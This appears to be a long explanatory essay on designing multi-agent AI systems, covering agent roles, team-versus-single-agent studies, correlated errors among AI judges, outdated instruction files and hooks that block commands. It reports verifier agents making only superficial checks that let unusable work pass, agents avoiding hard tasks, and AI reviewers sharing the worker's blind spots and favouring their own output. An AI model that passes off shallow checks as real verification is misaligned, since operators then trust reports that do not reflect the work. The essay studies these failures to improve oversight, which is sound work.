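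The design of the team can matter a great deal even when the model is the same. In 94 of 100 runs with the Qwen2.5-Coder model, ChatDev's agents didn't recognise that they had finished, compared with three of 100 for MetaGPT, another simulated software company. But MetaGPT's checks of its work were missing or incomplete in 51 runs, against 16 for ChatDev.

### What the verifiers checked

Systems with explicit verifiers generally had fewer failures, but many verifiers made only superficial checks, even when prompted to be thorough. They checked whether a program compiled (could be translated into a form the computer can run) or whether the programmer had left any "to do" notes. One chess program passed ChatDev's review although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess, and it was unusable.

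Cemri and colleagues then tried two changes to ChatDev on 32 programming tasks. For the first, they rewrote the role descriptions so that only the senior agent could end a discussion, because the chief product officer agent had sometimes done so before the chief executive agreed. They also told the verifiers to look for unusual cases specific to each task. Success rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. For the second, they added a check of the overall objective, sending work back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it satisfied every review. This raised success from the same 25.0% baseline to 40.6%.

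ChatDev succeeded on eight programs before the changes, 11 with the new role descriptions and 13 with the added check. Differences that small could be due to chance. On an easier set of programming problems, the success rate rose only from 89.6% to 90.3% and 91.5%, respectively. Both changes made it clearer which agent could declare the work finished and what it had to check first, without adding an agent.

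In a separate experiment on 200 mathematics problems, Cemri and colleagues did test a new verifier. They compared the original two-agent system with a three-agent version that included a verifier. They also tried giving the original two agents a clearer prompt with a section on checking the answer.

| Model | Original pair | Pair with a clearer prompt | Three agents, including a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
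| GPT-4 | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| GPT-4o | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |

With GPT-4, the verifier's small benefit could be due to chance. With GPT-4o, the verifier helped, but no more than the clearer prompt did, which needed no extra agent.

### Cursor's planners, workers and integrator

The models in these experiments date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones can sustain much longer projects. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes how the company behind the code editor Cursor ran hundreds of agents on one project. The company's first design gave all agents equal status. Each read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file.

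Cursor locked the agents' shared file so that only one agent could change it at a time and no two could claim the same task. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's change only if the file had changed since that agent read it. This worked more reliably, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so work went on for long periods without progress.

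Separating the roles solved most of these problems. Planners explored the project and created tasks, and workers completed them without having to coordinate with one another. After each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. With this design, agents spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code.

Cursor also tried an integrator, a role for quality control and resolving conflicts between changes. Lin reports that it "created more bottlenecks than it solved" and that workers could already handle conflicts themselves. Such a role can hold everyone up. For example, if 100 workers each finish one change an hour and an integrator can check only 30 an hour, the queue grows by 70 changes an hour. Planners have the opposite effect, because one planner can create work for many agents at once.

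Lin gives no success rates for the different designs, and Cursor has a commercial interest in showing that large teams of agents work. A million lines of code also measures volume, not quality. But the reported failures are useful evidence because a company has little reason to invent them. Cursor also removed the integrator after trying it, and few accounts of added roles describe removing one.

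### When a team beats one agent

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report a controlled comparison, which Cursor's account lacks. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. Every design had the same tools and the same total budget for reasoning.

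| Design | How it works | Success rate | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and another joins their results without checking them | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralized | Agents debate until they agree | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Centralized | An orchestrator assigns the work and checks it | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs agents that can also message each other | 45.2% | 44.3 |

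The teams took between 58% and 515% more turns than a single agent, yet only the decentralized team succeeded more often, and only slightly. On average, using a team lowered performance by 0.3%, but the effect varied greatly between tasks.

Centralized teams did best on financial analysis, raising success from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could analyze the regulatory news while a second analyzed the company's official filings and a third the effects on its operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

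Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on a planning benchmark based on Minecraft. Success fell from 56.8% for a single agent to 28.2% for centralized teams and 17.0% for independent ones. A single agent made a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although the first two jobs were unnecessary. The team used much of its budget on messages about the task.

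Teams also helped less when a single agent already did well. Kim and colleagues put the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. This threshold fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on software and command-line tasks, but the statistical evidence weakened once they allowed for having only six benchmarks. If the pattern holds, a better model can make an existing role unnecessary, so operators have reason to retest their roles after each upgrade.

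The equal budgets make this a hard test for teams, because each added agent leaves less reasoning for the others. An operator who adds a reviewer normally increases the total budget. The results therefore show whether a team is the best use of a fixed amount of computing, but a reviewer with its own budget might still improve accuracy.

### How errors spread through a team

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how often teams failed. Independent teams failed 63% of their tasks and single agents 53.4%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. The error measure didn't predict success once the analysis included other coordination overhead.

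An orchestrator did catch some kinds of error. Agents working alone forgot or left out something established earlier in 15.8–25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralized teams. The rate of contradictions fell from 12.3–18.7% to 9.1%. Independent teams had almost no such benefit, since nobody compared one agent's work with another's.

More connections between agents brought new errors. Agents misread messages, took on conflicting tasks or lost track of the shared state in 1.8% of cases in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones. A reviewer that talks only to the refund agent adds few chances for these mistakes. If it could also negotiate with the intake agent, the desk would need a way to decide which conversation took precedence.

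### Managers who see only reports

*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) studies groups in which every agent sees a different part of the evidence. Pavlova and Tanaka hide a country's flag and show each agent a small piece of it. The agents exchange guesses and reasons, and the group tries to name the country. Because the researchers know the answer and choose what each agent sees, they can tell whether the group lacked the evidence or failed to use it.

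When agents talked in pairs, accuracy rose until the group had 16 members and then declined. Small groups often lacked the decisive piece of evidence and agreed on the wrong country. Large groups had enough evidence but split over the answer. With one French flag, four agents had too little evidence, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru.

Another version of the flag game added a manager that read the agents' reports but never saw the flag. With the same eight observers, GPT-5.4 managers named the right country 57% of the time and GPT-4o managers 48%. But Kim and colleagues found that strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator. The tasks may explain the difference, since the manager in the flag game had to work out the answer from fragments, and better observers could not have given it more of the flag.

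Pavlova and Tanaka warn against applying their results directly to working systems. The refund desk has far fewer than 16 agents, but its reviewer is in much the same position as the manager in their study, because it reads the intake agent's case note instead of the customer's message. If the intake agent writes that the lamp cost $1,900, a $1,900 refund looks correct to the reviewer.

### Why more guards can mean less security

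Research on human organizations had already found reasons to doubt extra checkers. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. After a disaster, leaders have to show that they are acting, and adding guards is simple even when nobody is certain what caused the problem. The refund desk's manager created the reviewer after the $1,900 mistake for much the same reasons.

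Sagan described three ways for extra guards to backfire. The first is a shared cause of failure, which Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, explains with aircraft engines. Extra engines protect against one of them stopping, but each also brings another chance of a fire that destroys the whole plane. If a plane can fly on any one engine, its chance of crashing is roughly:

chance of a crash = q^n + nc

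Here n is the number of engines, q is the chance that an engine stops, and c is the chance that it starts a fatal fire. With invented values of one in 1,000 for q and one in ten million for c, a billion flights would have about a million crashes with one engine, 1,200 with two, 300 with three and 400 with four, so adding a fourth engine to a three-engine plane makes it more dangerous. At a nuclear site, the equivalent of the fire is a guard who secretly works for the attackers.

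Extra guards may also shirk because each relies on the others to notice trouble, and people who feel protected may take more risks.

Ghaffarzadegan tested these ideas in a computer simulation in which leaders hired more guards whenever security seemed too low. Shared causes of failure made the policy backfire. Security improved at first, then fell as infiltrators joined the larger force, and the leaders responded by hiring still more guards. According to the 2008 version of the paper, the simulation supported two of Sagan's three arguments. The exception was risk-taking, which didn't make the policy backfire on its own but left the site more exposed to a shared failure.

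How much shirking matters depends heavily on its assumed strength. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that Sagan's example starts with a guard who is 75% effective and subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each colleague added. Bunn replaced this subtraction with a 15% proportional reduction. The table shows the results for both versions, assuming that any one guard can stop the attack.

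| Guards | Each added colleague subtracts 15 points | Each added colleague reduces effectiveness by 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% |

Adding guards eventually does harm in both versions, but the force collapses only under Sagan's assumption. Bunn adds that a larger force makes it possible to require two people at any critical task, which makes it harder for one traitor to cause a catastrophe. R3 applies the same idea to refunds.

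Bunn's answer to the uncertainty was to collect data from mock attacks, which American nuclear sites already had to stage. An operator can run a similar test at almost no cost. For example, the refund desk's manager could put 50 wrong payments in a test queue and count how many the reviewer returns.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Of Sagan's three problems, shared causes of failure have the best evidence in AI systems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models that judge other models' work make the same errors. In a group of ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

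A standard formula gives the same result:

independent equivalent = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their errors. When r is 0.21, three judges are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones, ten to 3.5 and 100 to 4.6. Adding more judges never raises this figure above 4.8, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

More accurate judges don't solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found that errors overlapped even more among accurate frontier models, including models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports more shared errors among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or architecture.

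A refund agent and a reviewer that run on the same model should therefore share more errors than most pairs. That fits Vasileva's finding that one model's repeated attempts tend to fail in similar ways, and the blind spots that the CEO agent at Anthropic's shop shared with the shopkeeper. The reviewer may also rate the refund agent's work too highly. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites research showing that models prefer their own output when they act as judges.

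Suppose the refund agent gets 1% of large refunds wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of errors in ordinary tests. If their errors are unrelated, 0.2% of large refunds still go out wrong. If the reviewer catches only 30% of this agent's errors, 0.7% do. A manager who relied on the ordinary tests would expect much more protection than the reviewer provides.

Using different models is an obvious remedy, and it worked in the flag game, where mixed teams of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did best. The two models were about equally accurate but made different kinds of mistake. Tanaka told Engelland (2026), in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*, that "Voting only works if the population is diverse." Kim and colleagues had less success with mixed teams on a web research benchmark. Centralized mixed teams did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams using only the stronger model, while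 decentralized mixed teams did 2.0 points better. Mixing models can reduce performance if it means replacing a strong model with a weaker one.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, another type of automated judge, and finds that even these different kinds of judge tend to make mistakes in the same places. Choosing a more capable version from each supplier didn't remove the overlap. Some of the shared errors may come from unclear scoring instructions or disagreement among the human graders, which changing the model wouldn't fix.

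### Shirking and risk-taking

Some agents behave in ways that resemble shirking. Cursor's agents, when they had equal status, left the hard problems for others, and the verifiers in Cemri and colleagues' traces often did the minimum that could pass for a check. Ma and colleagues list diffusion of responsibility as a risk, along with the "verification vacuum" it can leave.

None of this shows that agents relax because they know somebody else will check. An agent may choose easy tasks because they are easier to finish, or make a shallow check because it doesn't know how to make a deeper one. An experiment could test this by telling some agents that a reviewer will see their work and others that nobody will. The refund desk would suit this experiment because R3 is in the shared instruction file, so the refund agent can see that somebody else will look at every large payment.

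The evidence that safeguards lead to greater risk-taking is the weakest of the three. None of these agent studies measured it, and the people who run the system may be more prone to it than the agents. With a reviewer in place, a manager might let the desk handle $5,000 refunds or stop reading the weekly payments. If the reviewer misses the same errors as the refund agent, the shop is then worse off than with one agent and a watchful manager.

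### Roles with different information

The best argument for separate roles is that they let copies of a model, which think alike, work from different information. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a seven-agent system that writes documents. A composer drafts the text, a checker compares its factual claims with the sources, and a critic judges its quality without seeing the sources. The database enforces these limits, so the critic cannot read the sources even if it tries.

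The critic has not read the sources, so it has to judge the document as an outside reader would. An agent that had read them might fill a gap in the argument from what it already knew, but the critic can only notice the gap. The checker, unlike the critic, can tell whether a claim is true. Waites compares this to auditing and peer review, where people all want an accurate result but have reasons to look for different faults.

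The system also lets agents refuse. When inadequate source material made a task impossible, the system reported this instead of inventing something. Waites attributes the refusal to rules that let agents pass problems upwards and that rank honesty above finishing the task. The agents that Cemri and colleagues studied often guessed when they should have asked, so a role that can pass problems on could be valuable.

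The evidence is preliminary. The paper is a draft built on case studies, and the system it describes wrote the text under Waites's direction. The case studies don't show how much the restrictions helped, because that would require a comparison with the same seven agents reading everything. But the idea fits the results of larger experiments. Teams did best at financial analysis, where each agent could investigate a different source, and groups in the flag game improved with size as long as new members brought evidence the group still needed.

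Giving agents different information also protects against a less obvious shared error that Ma and colleagues call false corroboration, in which several agents seem to confirm a fact but all took it from the same source. The refund desk's reviewer runs this risk whenever it checks a payment against the case note that the refund agent used.

The manager could fix that without adding an agent, by having the reviewer open the order and decide on the correct amount before seeing the proposed payment. The reviewer would then have found that the order was for a $19 lamp. A short program that refuses any refund larger than the price of the order would also have caught the error, without a reviewer.

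## When conditions change and the rules do not

Rules can leave an agent unprepared in two ways. An operator may fit them so closely to past failures that they do little to prevent new ones. R3 followed a single $1,900 overpayment, so it would not stop the refund desk from paying a hundred customers $19 too much. Rules can also outlast the conditions they were written for. R2 requires every refund to go to the card that paid for the order, which won't work for bank transfers once the shop starts accepting them. Either problem can occur in a rule book of any length, so neither proves that having many rules makes a system brittle.

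### Rules built from single cases

Ellison and Holden (2013), in *A Theory of Rule Development*, use a mathematical model to explain why a sensible manager writes rules that will sometimes be wrong. The manager knows the right decision in every case but can't write all of it down. The manager can only point to a past case and tell the employee to do the same in similar ones. In one example, a store manager learns that a mayor should have received a refund without a receipt, and that the same applies to anyone like the mayor. Whoever writes such a rule has to decide how similar a case must be for the rule to apply.

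The employee in the model follows every rule and has no competing interests, so bad decisions come only from gaps and errors in the rules. If no rule applies, the employee guesses.

The same reasoning applies to an invented problem at the refund desk, which has to decide when to inspect returned coats before paying. Suppose customers return 100 coats a month. The saving from inspecting rather than guessing rises steadily from zero at the start of January to $10 per coat at the end of March, after a winter's wear, then falls steadily to zero at the end of June. In the second half of the year most coats are unworn, so inspections mainly delay honest customers, and the loss reaches $10 per coat at the end of September.

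The first worn coat arrives in mid-May. The manager can tell the agent to inspect coats returned up to a set number of weeks before or after that date, with the same limit in both directions. A rule that is never wrong can extend only six weeks each way, because inspections stop being worthwhile at the end of June. It gains $1,500 a year. Extending the rule to three months each way gains $2,250, even though it is then wrong throughout July and the first half of August. The manager widens the rule until the gain at one end, $5 per coat in mid-February, equals the loss at the other, $5 per coat in mid-August.

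| First case arrives | Best rule the manager can write | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | Inspect from January to June | $3,000 |
| Mid-May | Inspect from mid-February to mid-August | $2,250 |
| End of June | Any rule loses as much as it gains | $0 |

The quality of the rule therefore depends partly on luck. Early choices also constrain later ones if the manager can't change existing rules. Suppose a customer complains on September 1 that an inspection delayed the refund for an unworn coat. The manager wants a rule against inspecting coats for three months before and after that date. But the first rule already covers the period up to mid-August, and the new one must extend equally in both directions without overlapping it, so it can cover only mid-August to mid-September.

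A patient manager would anticipate this and make the first rule narrower, or write no rule at all if the first case were a poor example. Ellison and Holden suggest that such accidents of history could explain why similar firms perform differently for years. But if the manager can rewrite the whole rule book at any time, early mistakes only delay good rules.

The problem should be temporary for operators who remember why they wrote their rules, because they can rewrite an instruction file whenever they like. Those who have forgotten, as Chakrabarti suspects many have, may in practice only be able to add more rules. The model doesn't cover forgetting, because its manager remembers every past case and knows the right answer to each. It also assumes that the mix of cases never changes, so it explains why rules fit new cases badly but not why they become outdated.

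### Testing rules on new tasks

A rule written after a failure usually looks good when the operator tries it on that failure. A fairer test uses held-out tasks, which the operator did not use when writing the rule. Machine-learning researchers say a system has overfitted if it improves on the original tasks but not on the held-out ones.

In *I used autoresearch to improve my AGENTS.md, measured against real tasks*, Redmond (2026) had Codex write eight successive versions of one software project's AGENTS.md file and score each on five past changes to the code. Redmond then tested the most promising version, the seventh, on ten other changes.

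| Change from the original file | Five tuning tasks | Ten held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passing their tests | +20 points | None |
| Correctness, as judged by an AI reviewer | None | −0.20 |
| Keeping to the scope of the task, on a scale of 0 to 4 | −0.28 | −0.49 |
| Tokens read | −10.4 million | +17.8 million |

The 20-point gain came from a single task, and ten held-out tasks are too few to establish that the new file was worse. Redmond also ran the test with his own tool, Stet. The experiment is more useful as an illustration of how reasonable rules can misfire. One version included a rule to treat a task's scope as part of getting it right, and the agent could take a small scope as permission to skip required work. Another included a rule to reuse existing code before adding anything new, and that version scored badly even though the tests still passed.

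In a larger experiment, the gains also failed to carry over. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, let agents repeatedly revise their own scaffold, including its prompts and tools, after working through 45 command-line tasks. They used ten more tasks to pick the best version and 34 others for the final test. Average success across three models was 63.2% with both the original and the revised scaffold. Wang and colleagues call this severe overfitting. That may be too strong, because the revisions helped little even when they tuned and tested on the same tasks in a separate experiment, where success rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%.

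In other experiments, improvements did carry over, especially when the original failures were varied. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, had agents improve a 49-line scaffold using tasks from five benchmarks. The two stronger models gained about five percentage points on held-out tasks from the same benchmarks. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports a gain of 5.9 points on a benchmark after tuning on a different set of training tasks. By contrast, in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), agents tuned a scaffold on just three tasks, and it helped with similar tasks but gave no clear benefit on unrelated ones.

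The kind of fix matters too, because a fix for a general fault will help wherever the fault occurs, unlike a rule about one customer's coat. Xu's scaffold for GPT-5.6 Sol also did much better on five benchmarks not used in the first round of tuning, but almost all of that gain came from one of them. The original scaffold passed the full output of every command to the model, and on that benchmark a search could return so much text that the run crashed. The revised scaffold shortened the output, and success rose from 34% to 90%.

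Facts about a project also seem to carry over to new tasks within it. In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, Shepard and Albrecht (2026) had a model invent bugs in 12 software projects, try to fix them and revise each project's guidance where it failed. On 500 real problems from those projects, an agent solved 33.0% with the revised guidance, 28.3% with an earlier general version and 25.5% with none. The revised guidance seems to have helped mainly by directing the agent to the right file, and it did not make the agent's finished repairs more accurate.

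A system is brittle if its rules make it do worse on new tasks than it would without them. There is less evidence of this than of rules that simply stop helping. In *EMHO* (2026), which tuned scaffolds for agents that navigate and handle objects, later versions sometimes did worse on held-out tasks than earlier ones, but the tuned scaffolds still did better than the original. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) found that a tuned scaffold did harm on unfamiliar sets of texts to classify. On every set, it found the right answer within 64 attempts for fewer texts than the original scaffold did, although its first attempt was sometimes slightly more accurate.

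The clearest case of harm involves a single rule. After the first round of tuning, Xu had GPT-5.6 Sol adapt its scaffold to a new kind of task. Its score on GAIA2, one of the original benchmarks, then fell from 47% to 38%. Xu traced the fall to a rule from the final update that made one category of GAIA2 tasks impossible to complete.

Xu had tried to guard against this by rerunning 20 tasks that the agent had already solved, four from each of the five original benchmarks, but none belonged to the affected category. A random sample of four tasks would miss a category that makes up a fifth of a benchmark 41% of the time. An operator who tests a new refund rule on a few recent cases has the same problem, because the rule may cause harm in a kind of case that comes up only once a month.

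This kind of damage may be common. *Harness-S* (2026) reports that changes to a scaffold often fix some failures but break tasks the agent could previously do.

### Instruction files and the code they describe

Agents treat an instruction file as up to date, but the project it describes keeps changing. Two studies from late 2026 compared such files with the code and found very different error rates.

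In *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, Gholinejad (2026) examined 452 of the most popular projects on GitHub in October. Nearly half had an instruction file in one of the usual places. In the median file that named any paths (file and folder locations), 9.5% to 22% of the paths led nowhere, depending on what counted as a path. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 paths from 3,346 projects and estimated that only 2.2% were wrong.

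Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as an error. Gholinejad, whose figure is higher, counted a file name without a folder as unresolved unless the file was in the main folder or next to the instruction file. Ghimire and Damian left out most such names, and accepted a path that matched the end of a longer one. They also reviewed 180 apparent errors in instruction files by hand and found that only 42% were real. The others included made-up examples and files that the software creates when it runs. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate of how often a file misleads an agent, although the two samples also differ.

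Even the real errors were often there from the start. Ghimire and Damian estimate that 56% of the wrong paths had never existed while the file mentioned them, for example because someone had described a folder that nobody then created. Gholinejad found no sign that files became less accurate when they were left unchanged as the project developed. When code moved, developers or their agents corrected 61% of the outdated paths, usually in the same commit. The rest tended to remain, and had been wrong for a median of 59 days.

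The same projects' README files, which are written for people, were no better. Their estimated error rate was 3.5%, so there is little sign that developers neglect documentation more when it is written for agents.

Ghimire and Damian also checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, and these fared worse than the paths. They confirmed that the code already violated 33 of the rules, or 18%, on the day each was written. In most cases the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. One project banned a library called MUI because the team was "actively removing it", but the code still used it in 132 places. By the end of the study, that number had fallen to 74.

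A rule like this describes the program the team wants before the code matches it, and most such rules don't mention that the change is still under way. An agent that reads the ban and then finds 132 violations has to guess whether to follow the ban or the existing code. Only four of the 184 rules seemed to hold at first and fail later, but the study could follow the median file for only 67 days.

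Neither study could detect a rule whose reason had disappeared. If inspections at the warehouse made R4 unnecessary, its wording would still be clear and no program could detect a problem with it. *What an AI Methodology Forgets*, an account by one game developer, describes a rule that kept warning agents about a problem for a week after the developer had fixed it. The developer had added 48 rules in three weeks and retired two. Like Merton's story of Balchen, the account exists because somebody noticed a rule failing, so it can't show how often rules become outdated.

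### When the model changes

The agent itself is one of the conditions that can change. An operator may replace the underlying model several times a year and keep the same rules and roles, even though many of them exist to make up for the old model's weaknesses.

In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic describes each part of a scaffold as an assumption about what the model can't do on its own. One of its engineers had built a system in which a planner turned a short request into a detailed specification, a generator wrote the program, and an evaluator tested it. The table shows what the engineer did with the parts of this system and an earlier one as new models arrived.

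| Part of the scaffold | Weakness it made up for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the agent with a clean context | Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish when it thought its context was nearly full | Dropped with Opus 4.5, which largely stopped doing this |
| Dividing the work into short stages | The model lost track of long tasks | Dropped with Opus 4.6, which worked coherently for over two hours |
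| Evaluator | The model missed its own mistakes | Reduced from a check after every stage to checks at the end |
| Planner | The model attempted too little when given only a short request | Kept |

The engineer first tried removing many parts at once, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which parts mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator was unnecessary on tasks the model could already do reliably, but it still caught serious faults in harder ones, such as a music program's record button that did not record anything.

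These findings come from one engineer's judgement of a few long runs, without repeated trials. They fit Kim and colleagues' finding that teams helped less once a single agent did well. They are evidence of waste more than of brittleness, because an evaluator that a better model no longer needs adds time and cost, but the program still works.

A change of model can do much more damage when the instructions don't suit the new one. Shepard and Albrecht gave Nemotron, a small model, the guidance that Qwen3.5, another model of similar size, had refined for itself. Nemotron solved 28.4% of the problems with no guidance, 27.0% with guidance it had refined itself and 13.2% with Qwen's. It often responded to Qwen's detailed instructions by describing what it would do instead of doing it.

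Even a simple instruction to keep the first repair minimal affected the models differently. It caused no obvious trouble for Qwen, but Nemotron followed it too literally, in one case adding a line to load a tool that it never used. The researchers ran each Nemotron test only once. Both models are also small, and larger ones may adapt better. The scaffold in *Beyond Final Scores*, for instance, still helped slightly when moved to GPT-5.5. But the drop for Nemotron was large enough that an operator should retest an instruction file before using it with a new model.

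### Whether more rules make a system more brittle

None of these studies varied the number of rules and then tested agents on unfamiliar cases. Cursor's remark that too much structure creates fragility is an impression from one project. The closest evidence is mixed. In early trials with no limit on new code, Xu found that the scaffold filled up with patterns that held only for individual tasks, so Xu capped how much each update could add. But Shepard and Albrecht's refined guidance, though 63% longer than the version it replaced, worked better on new problems for the model that had written it. In the GAIA2 case, a single bad rule was enough to cause a failure.

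A larger number of rules could still matter by making it more likely that at least one of them is out of date. Gholinejad uses a simple formula for this:

share of tasks that rely on something outdated = 1 − (1 − s)^k

Here s is the chance that an item is outdated, and k is the number of items the agent consults for a task. If 2% of rules are outdated, an agent that consults five of them relies on an outdated rule in 10% of tasks. If it consults 39, the length of the median instruction file in Chakrabarti's data, the figure is 55%. As with joint compliance, the formula assumes independence and counts only the rules the agent uses for a task. An outdated rule may also do no harm in a particular case.

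If this is the main way long rule books cause trouble, agents should handle unusual cases about as well with a long file of current rules as with a short one. The refund desk's manager could test this by writing four instruction files: a short and a long one with only current rules, and a short and a long one with a tenth of the rules out of date. The agents would then handle the same unusual cases, such as a recalled kettle or an order paid by bank transfer, under each file and with no rules at all. If they did worse with the long, current file than with the short, current one, the number of rules would be a problem in itself.

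## Removing rules and enforcing them in software

An operator who wants to shorten an instruction file has to know which rules still matter, which is hard to tell from most files. Recording the reason for each rule could make this clear. Operators can also move rules into software, set expiry dates or cap the number of rules. Firms and governments tried similar remedies long before anyone wrote instructions for agents.

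### Recording why a rule exists

Chakrabarti ran an experiment to find out whether recorded reasons keep instruction lists short. It used tasks from IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check, such as avoiding commas or writing a set number of paragraphs. Each task became a small "world". Chakrabarti hid its two or three instructions, kept the programs that check them, and had a language model describe the task in general terms, such as drafting a product announcement. Another model, the maintainer, had to rediscover the hidden instructions by trial and error. Each round had three steps:

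1. A writing agent did the task under the maintainer's current list of instructions.
2. Software checked the result against two of the hidden instructions. It described any failure vaguely, for example as the wrong number of sentences, without giving the right number.
3. A new maintainer with no memory of earlier rounds added or deleted instructions.

In some runs, the maintainer also attached a comment to each change. The comment recorded the failure that prompted the change, a guess at the hidden requirement, what would disprove the guess, and which guesses had already failed. Later maintainers could read the comments, but software removed them before the writing agent saw the list.

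Because Chakrabarti knew the original instructions, the experiment could measure how bloated each list became:

excess size = (instructions on the list ÷ instructions in the hidden original) − 1

The table shows the results for 184 worlds after 51 rounds.

| Comments available to the maintainer | Instructions on the list | Excess size | Hidden instructions obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | +211.3% | 44.0% |
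| Generic comments unrelated to the task | 5.3 | +147.9% | 42.6% |
| Earlier maintainers' reasons | 2.2 | +1.4% | 44.0% |

Without recorded reasons, the lists grew to three times the necessary length and worked no better. But 44% is poor, since the writing agent followed about 86% of the instructions when it received the originals. With recorded reasons, the lists were the right length but often contained the wrong rules.

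Shorter runs tested why the comments helped. Maintainers that wrote reasons but could not read earlier ones lost about half of the benefit. Comments from unrelated worlds kept lists short, but compliance was 5.1 percentage points lower than with relevant reasons, so a short list doesn't prove that the pruning was good. The structured comments eliminated the excess growth, but free-form notes on strategy did almost nothing to limit it. On the refund desk, "people abuse returns" would be a weak reason for R4. A better one would mention the worn coat and say that the rule becomes unnecessary once the warehouse inspects returns.

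Comments explaining the reasons for instructions mattered more when the maintainer was a more capable model. Without comments, Claude Haiku 4.5 ended with 1.7 times the original number of instructions, and Claude Opus 5 ended with 6.7 times.

Chakrabarti also tried the method on 11 real instruction files that their projects had completely rewritten. A model read each project's history up to the rewrite and reconstructed a reason for every instruction. Another model then pruned the old file, with or without those reasons. Agents attempted 37 later tasks under each version, and two models judged their compliance.

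| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| The old file | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| The project's own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| A model's pruning without reasons | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| A model's pruning with reasons | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Pruning with reasons scored higher than the rewrite, but only 2.1 points higher than leaving the file alone. The choice of tasks also favoured the old file and its pruned versions, because Chakrabarti kept only tasks on which the agent had obeyed at least one instruction under the old file. The judges scored only instructions that remained in the rewrite, so deleting any other useful rule would not have lowered the score.

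None of these tests covered rules that rarely apply. Chakrabarti advises keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety rules from automatic pruning.

### A short map and many small checks

OpenAI's team took a different approach when its single large AGENTS.md failed. Lopopolo blames the failure on the crowding and stale rules, but also says that agents could not tell what mattered when the file marked everything as important, and that software could not easily check whether one long document was complete or current.

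The team cut AGENTS.md to about 100 lines and made it a guide to a folder of design documents, plans and quality grades. Agents open the documents they need. Automatic checks test whether the documents are current and link to one another. An agent also regularly looks for outdated passages and proposes corrections.

The team also moved rules into linters, programs that inspect code for violations. When written guidance isn't enough, Lopopolo writes, "we promote the rule into code". One rule specifies which layers of the product may depend on which others. When an agent breaks it, the linter rejects the code with an error message that explains how to fix the violation, so the agent reads the detailed instruction only when it needs it.

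Lopopolo gives no before-and-after figures, and the team changed too much at once to isolate the effect of a shorter file. In McMillan's experiment, file length had no detectable effect on whether agents followed one rule, which suggests that the checks may have mattered more than the shorter file. A map can also fail if agents don't open the documents it points to, just as they rarely opened open-source projects' policies on AI contributions.

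The team uses few checks that block work, because its agents can correct mistakes with little effort and waiting would cause long delays. It used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code, but now background agents find deviations and propose small repairs. The refund desk could correct a clumsy sentence in its instructions this way, but it needs a check before it pays a refund, because money paid to a thief is hard to recover.

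### Blocking an action before it happens

In Claude Code, such a check takes the form of a hook, a small program that runs at a set point in the agent's work. Anthropic's documentation describes a hook that runs after the model has written the details of a tool call but before the software processes it. Suppose the model decides to run "rm -rf /tmp/build", a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. Anthropic explains what happens next:

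1. Claude Code checks whether a hook covers this tool and this type of command.
2. If one does, Claude Code runs the hook's script and passes it the command.
3. The script finds "rm -rf" in the text and returns a decision to deny the call.
4. Claude Code blocks the command and the agent continues its work.

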